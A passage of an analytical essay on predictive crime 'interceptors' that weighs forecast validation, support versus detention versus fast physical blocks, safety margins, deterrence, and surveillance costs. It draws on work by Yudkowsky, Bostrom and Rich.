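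Acting on a forecast can also cause harm by making the forecast come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. A hospital predicts who will live longest and treats only those patients. People with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they go untreated and die sooner, although radiotherapy would have helped them more than the others. The model then seems to distinguish the two groups at least as well as before.

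The same could happen to a man whom the police flag as dangerous. Suppose the police flag 100 men, 10 of whom would have attacked someone anyway. Some of the men lose their jobs and homes because of the flag, and as a result 15 attack someone. The forecasts look better because more of the flagged men attacked, although the police have made things worse.

Good prevention has the opposite effect, making the forecasts look like false alarms. If the police stop most of the attacks, few of the flagged men attack anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy may be what a hospital should want. They also prove that, in the situations they study, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, so it is useless for making decisions.

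An interceptor can avoid some of this confusion by predicting what the man will do if nobody intervenes, which is how prediction confidence was defined at the start. But whenever it intervenes, nobody can observe what he would have done otherwise.

### Checking a forecast after acting on it

Some of an interceptor's mistakes remain visible, because any attacker it misses carries out an attack. In the 1,000-person example, a perfect interceptor that detains the 50 future offenders a day ahead leaves five attacks, while one that detains 50 people at random leaves about 48. Anyone who knew how many attacks to expect could tell the two apart.

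False positives are much harder to detect. An interceptor that detained the same 50 offenders and 500 harmless people would also leave five attacks. The 500 would say they had never meant to hurt anyone, but the 50 might say the same. Finding a weapon or a written plan helps to tell them apart, though it doesn't prove that the person would have carried out the attack.

The problem gets worse if the interceptor learns from its own results. Men who follow a former partner and then buy a knife would very rarely be recorded as attacking, because the police stop them each time. A program trained on those records could rate such men as safe.

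One solution is to test the interceptor on past cases, so that no one has to let a new attack go ahead. AI forecasting companies already do something like this by giving a system only the information available before an event and asking it to predict what happened. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an interceptor flags fewer than 1 in 900,000 innocent people, testers would need to run it on the records of about 2.7 million such people without a single false alarm. Even then, old records might be a poor guide once people knew about the interceptor and changed how they behaved.

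The more direct way to check the forecasts is to delay intervening in some cases. Suppose the interceptor is 90 per cent sure that each of ten men will act, and waits until the last minute to see what they do. If nine go ahead, the forecasts are probably about right. If each man's true chance of going ahead were only 50 per cent, nine or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time.

But this test puts the victims at risk. If force stops 70 per cent of attacks, about 2.7 of the nine would succeed, compared with 0.9 if the interceptor had detained all ten men. The test therefore allows nearly two more attacks to succeed, which no one could justify when the crime is murder. A faster interceptor could run the test with less danger. Testing forecasts of minor offences such as shoplifting would also be much safer, but an interceptor that predicts shoplifting well may not predict murder well.

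Without such a test, an interceptor that claims 99 per cent confidence could be far less reliable than that, and the people it detains would have no good way to show it.

### What would stop him?

An interceptor can know who will attack without knowing which measure would work. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, by Liu, Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of students at risk of leaving college. Poor midterm grades may predict who will leave, but they don't show whether a student needs tutoring or needs money because long hours at work leave no time to study.

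In a simple version of their model, a student stays only if she has both enough money and the right preparation. A quarter of students lack the money and a quarter lack the preparation, independently of each other. Keeping a student is worth 1, and the college can fix one of the two problems for 0.2. By their formulas, a perfect forecast of who will leave is worth 0.10 per student. A test that shows only which students have enough money but lack preparation is worth 0.175, even though it is worse at predicting who will leave. They prove that knowing the outcome is never the best guide to action unless a single action is decisive.

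Detention almost always prevents the attack for as long as it lasts, whatever the man's reasons are. A conversation is likely to work only if it deals with what is driving him, such as drink, despair or a custody dispute. So an interceptor that can predict who will attack, but not why, has a reason to prefer harsher measures. This makes it less likely that accurate prediction would naturally lead to gentle prevention.

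The interceptor needs to know what would happen if a friend talked to the man, or if he began treatment. Forecasters call these conditional questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them.

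A correct answer to a conditional question, such as how often men attack if their friends talk to them, can still mislead. These men may attack less often because they are the kind of men who have close friends. To test whether the conversation itself helps, researchers could randomly assign men different kinds of support. No one would have to go without help, as they would in a test that lets attacks approach.

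If the interceptor learned in this way which support suits which man, and support then prevented 90 per cent of attacks instead of 60, support would be worth 44,950 units under perfect prediction. Detention would be worth 44,000, so the best time to act would then be a month ahead.

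## Does superhuman speed make it best to wait until the last moment?

An interceptor must leave enough time before the harm to notice the act, reach the person and block them. Faster reactions shorten that time, so the interceptor can wait longer. A machine already in the room might need a twentieth of a second. But better prediction can make it best to act earlier if it reveals which help would work.

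A fast enough interceptor can still stop a man after his own last chance to stop himself has passed. People in the pedal experiment could not fully cancel a movement in the last fifth of a second before their muscles became active. A machine that needs only a twentieth of a second to intervene could wait until the man's arm is moving and he can hardly stop it himself, so it would no longer have to predict whether he will change his mind.

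Reacting faster can also make the block gentler, because stopping a moving arm takes less force if the force acts for longer. Suppose the arm and knife weigh 3 kg and move at 6 metres a second. Stopping them in a hundredth of a second takes an average force of 1,800 newtons, which might break a bone. Taking a tenth of a second instead reduces the force to 180 newtons, about the weight of a heavy suitcase. Reacting early enough can also let a bodyguard catch an attacker's wrist when he might otherwise have to shoot.

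### The 1,000-person example with a fast block

Last-minute force originally prevented 70 per cent of the acts and imposed a burden of 200 units on each person. Suppose instead that a very fast interceptor blocks 99.9 per cent of acts and imposes a burden of 2 units on each person. Using the ordinary last-minute evidence, it acts against the 50 future offenders and one harmless person. It prevents 49,950 units of harm and imposes a total burden of 102, for a net value of about 49,850.

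| Measure | Net value, ordinary prediction | Net value, perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 29,000 | 29,950 |
| Detention | 38,700 | 44,000 |
| Force | 24,800 | 25,000 |
| All three in turn | 45,600 | 48,550 |
| Fast block | 49,848 | 49,850 |

Perfect prediction adds only 2 units to the value of the fast block, because it spares one harmless person. Even with ordinary prediction, the fast block is worth more than any of the other measures would be with perfect prediction.

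The block's value depends more on its reliability than on its low burden. If it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time but imposed a burden of 200, it would be worth 39,750, slightly more than detention. If it succeeded only 70 per cent of the time but imposed a burden of 2, it would be worth about 34,900, less than detention.

With the fast block, the weight given to innocent people's burdens also matters much less. Even if those burdens count 150 times, the block is still worth 49,550 units.

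### Societies where crimes fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a civilisation protected in roughly this way in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In his "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligent AI acts as the operating system of the solar system. People can do anything they like with the matter they control until they try to harm someone else. If a man tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at your house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky used the scenario to argue that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", though he admitted that it sounded like a child's fantasy.

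Yudkowsky was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent communities. He thought that sooner or later one community would attack the rest. If every community had perfect defences, its rulers could torture people inside it and nobody could rescue them. A single system underlying all the communities would prevent both the attacks and the torture. He thought people fear that much power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that tendency. He acknowledged that his conclusion depended on this.

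Yudkowsky favoured the Sysop scenario, but called this his personal opinion and said that an AI's programmers should not decide the matter. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the scenario a prediction that was "not intrinsic to Friendliness", his term for an AI's benevolence. He expected a benevolent superintelligence to reject the scenario if it proved unnecessary. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what such an AI should aim for. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* summarises a blog post by someone who attended an early talk he gave about the Sysop. It reports that the audience of five objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

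Michael Rich, an American law professor, considered more modest technology in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). He uses the term *impossibility structure* for a government mandate that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone. A camera at a traffic light discourages drivers from running a red light, whereas a car that brakes by itself prevents them from doing so. His main example is a sensor, then under development by the American government and carmakers, that would prevent anyone from driving drunk.

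Rich points out that if nobody can commit a crime, nobody has to go to prison for it, and the police don't have to decide whom to stop or prosecute, a decision that prejudice could affect. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes his view that such perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty state of mind. But for most other offences, he thinks it threatens people's right to think freely, even about crime.

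A last-moment block largely avoids this objection, because it stops the knife but leaves the man's thoughts alone. Mendlow's *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* defends a right against direct and forcible manipulation of the mind. A drug that suppressed violent urges would seem to violate that right, whereas catching someone's wrist would not. The interceptor still has to understand some of the context, though, or it might stop a surgeon from operating.

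The policing system that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is closer to a staged response than to last-moment interception, because it would try to catch people when they begin to prepare an attack. Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will make mass destruction so easy that civilisation could hardly survive without extremely effective policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious activity. An officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. Arrest is possible if the person ignores repeated warnings.

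Bostrom says the possibility of such an invention is a reason to develop this kind of policing, but he doesn't decide whether we should overall. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The newspaper also says he suggested such a system in a conversation with the head of TED.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, a murderer may have to live with a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him everywhere to stop him killing again. This requires watching far fewer people than Bostrom's system, but does not prevent a first murder.

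### Harms with no clear last moment

A fast block works best against a single sudden act, such as a stabbing, but abuse can consist of hundreds of small acts. Suppose a man harms his partner through 200 incidents of 5 units each, which together do as much harm as one attack in the example. If blocking an incident imposes a burden of 2 units, it is worthwhile only when the interceptor estimates a more than 40 per cent chance that the incident is abusive. That can be hard to judge, because a man asking his partner where she has been may be making ordinary conversation or controlling her. Even if the interceptor always identified abuse correctly, it would have to interrupt the couple repeatedly, whereas helping her to leave might end the abuse.

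With a pathogen, the deaths may come weeks after the last chance to prevent them. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in a month. So even a very fast interceptor has to act before the release. The deadline may come earlier still, when someone publishes the instructions. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a laboratory's latest result to cause mass destruction. Stopping the blogger achieves little once enough people have copied the post.

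Many people can also cause harm together. If 1,000 strangers each send one cruel message to the same person, no single message does much of the damage, so blocking only the last few would prevent little of it. Other shared harms leave more time to respond. Bostrom points out that dangerous levels of greenhouse gases take time to build up, so a state can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. If ten plotters each bring a lawful component of a bomb, the interceptor can still stop whoever tries to set it off.

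The woman in the running example may suffer for months before any attack. Even if a machine is certain to catch the knife, she will be frightened unless she knows about the machine and trusts it. Waiting also means the man becomes guilty of trying to kill her.

The fast block's value of about 49,850 leaves out both of these harms. Without them, offering support to all 1,000 people before using the block lowers the net value by 910 units, because the block would have stopped nearly all the same acts anyway. But support persuades 30 of the future offenders to give up, so the interceptor should offer it first if each success spares the victim and the offender a combined harm of more than about 30 units. That is only 3 per cent of the harm of an attack, so there is still a case for speaking to the man early, even with an almost perfect block.

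### Only one chance

An interceptor that acts early can spread its work over months, but one that waits must deal with every attack when it happens. It therefore needs enough capacity to stop the largest attack that anyone could coordinate. In 2006, for example, plotters planned to blow up seven airliners. An interceptor that could block only five attacks at once might cope for years with people acting separately, and then lose two aircraft to a plot like that.

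A success rate of 99.9 per cent can also be misleading. It might mean that each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, or that the whole system stops working one day in 1,000. If 50 attackers strike on random days, an average of 0.05 attacks succeed in either case. But if they find out when the system is down and wait for that day, all 50 succeed.

More serious harm can justify acting earlier, even when a fast block is available. In the example, the block leaves so little risk that adding support or detention burdens people for almost no benefit. But if each act caused more than about 31,000 units of harm, 31 times as much as before, it would be worth offering everyone support as well. Above about 42,000 units, adding detention would also be worthwhile. An interceptor that can safely wait for a man with a knife should therefore act earlier against someone planning to kill dozens of people.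 These figures assume that the block is at least as reliable against large attacks, which is probably optimistic.

### How large should the safety margin be?

The interceptor has to start early enough to allow for its own errors. It may be slower than usual, and it may misjudge when the blow will land. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

margin = average response time + z × √(response error² + timing error²)

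Each error is a standard deviation, and z depends on how often the interceptor is allowed to be late. z is about 3.1 if it may be late once in 1,000 attempts, and about 4.75 if it may be late once in a million.

Suppose a bodyguard takes 0.4 seconds on average to respond, with a response error of 0.1 seconds and a timing error of 0.2 seconds. To be late only once in 1,000 times, he must start about 1.1 seconds before the blow. A machine with an average response of 0.05 seconds, a response error of 0.01 seconds and a timing error of 0.04 seconds can wait until 0.18 seconds before the blow. To be late only once in a million times, it would have to start at 0.25 seconds, just 0.07 seconds earlier.

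A few extra hundredths of a second cannot make a machine extremely reliable, because they don't fix failures such as a software crash or a covered camera. If such failures happen once in 10,000 attempts, the interceptor can do better than that only by leaving time for a backup. If the backup is a guard outside the door who needs three seconds, the machine has to start more than three seconds before the blow, when the man might still change his mind.

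The backup must not fail for the same reasons as the machine. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million. But if a tenth of the machine's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a power cut, both will fail about once in 10,000.

A larger time margin is easier to justify when the block is gentle. If an attack would do 1,000 units of harm, preventing one more attack justifies up to about 500 needless blocks when each imposes a burden of 2 units, but only five when each imposes 200. An interceptor that can catch a man's wrist should therefore leave a larger margin than one that has to shoot him.

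The designers may also be wrong about how often the interceptor fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. They couldn't wait for that many real attempted murders, so they would have to stage most of the attacks, and staged attacks may be less inventive than real ones. Until the interceptor has a good record, it should act earlier than its estimated error rate suggests.

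### How people would behave if they knew they would be stopped

Many people would probably stop attempting crimes they expected to fail. Rich suggests they might come to think of these crimes as things one doesn't do, and then put pressure on anyone who still tried. But Bostrom thinks perhaps more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. The prospect of punishment would not deter these people, but knowing they would fail might discourage some of them.

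Rich argues that other people, who have no wish to break the law, may become less careful if a machine will prevent any real crime. A man might swing a knife at his brother during an argument, trusting the machine to stop the knife. A court could then no longer treat the attempt as good evidence that he meant to kill, because an innocent person who relied on the machine would look the same as a would-be murderer.

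In the 1,000-person example, recklessness would have to be very common to outweigh the benefit. Even if attempts rose from 50 to 500, the block would let through an average of 0.5 attacks, compared with nine or ten with detention alone.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem if the attacker goes free after being blocked. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, someone who attacks every day for a year has about a 31 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. He may also learn from each failure where the machine is weak, so even a very reliable block has to be followed by arrest or treatment.

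He might also switch to poisoning his victim, or commit a different crime that the machine does not prevent. Rich warns that only the luckiest, most skilful or most determined offenders would still succeed. If the police had moved officers to other work because the crime had become rare, the most dangerous people might escape punishment.

Some crimes are also worth committing. Rich's examples include speeding to get an injured person to hospital and a ship's captain entering a forbidden port in a storm. Normally the authorities can decide not to prosecute, or a court can accept a defence of necessity. A machine that blocks the act needs an exception set in advance, which other people may abuse by faking an emergency.

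The effect on people's character is the hardest to measure. Rich argues that punishment teaches people that a crime is wrong as well as forbidden, and that this lesson is lost if nobody can commit the crime. In a column about drunk driving, *In My Words*, Rich asks how much we value the freedom to sometimes make the wrong choice when the consequences can be terrible. A man who drives home sober only because his car would not start if he were drunk has not had to restrain himself.

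Superhuman speed weakens one advantage of waiting. Smilansky wanted a would-be offender to have the chance to choose rightly. If the man knows that a machine will always catch the knife, he can still choose whether to attack, but not whether the woman lives. Keeping the machine secret would preserve that choice, but then the machine would not deter him or reassure her. I doubt that preserving his choice could ever justify letting someone die, because people can practise self-control in many less dangerous ways, such as keeping promises and holding their tempers.

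### The burden of constant observation

Even a very fast interceptor can act at the last moment only if it is already watching the potential attacker or the potential victim, or is built into the weapon. The figures for the fast block don't include the burden of this watching.

Suppose each day of being watched imposes one unit of burden on a person, as in the earlier comparison of measures. Watching all 1,000 people for a month then imposes 30,000 units, which reduces the value of the fast block from about 49,850 to about 19,850. Offering everyone support would be better, because it requires no watching and so is still worth 29,000.

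Accurate prediction then becomes valuable again. If the interceptor knows a month ahead which 50 people will offend, it can watch only them, at a burden of 1,500. The fast block is then worth 48,350 units. Perfect prediction now adds about 28,500 units, compared with only 2 when watching was free.

Watching a whole population is much harder to justify. If 100 people out of 10 million will each commit an attack this year, preventing every attack avoids 100,000 units of harm, or 0.01 units per person. Watching everyone for a year is then worthwhile only if it burdens the average person less than a hundredth as much as one offer of support does.

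Bostrom's argument concerns much greater harms. If one person in a million would destroy a city of a million people, and each death counts as 1,000 units of harm, surveillance that prevents this averts 1,000 units of harm per person watched. That is enough to outweigh even quite oppressive surveillance. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

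The threshold for detention was 1 in 45 when the harm was 1,000 units. For an attack a million times worse, it falls to 1 in 45 million, which might mean locking up nearly everyone. Bostrom mentions a much higher threshold, at which people would be detained if they had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Watching everyone would at least avoid imprisoning those hundred people.

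But Bostrom warns that people who believe everything they say and do is recorded may become more cautious and conventional. A majority could use the system against people with unpopular beliefs, and a dictator could use it to prevent a rebellion. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off until an emergency, but accepts that this too would make oppression more likely.

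The freedom lost to observation depends on what the interceptor records. Rich notes that a device to stop speeding needs to measure only the car's speed, although there would be pressure to add location tracking. Some measures, such as automatic bolts on every door, need no information. A machine that detected a moving blade and kept no recording would intrude much less than Bostrom's tags, but it would miss poisonings and leave less evidence for correcting its mistakes.

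Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. This is hard to combine with last-moment interception, because nobody can consult the parties in a twentieth of a second. They would have to agree beforehand on a short list of acts the machine may block, and check afterwards that it had blocked nothing else.
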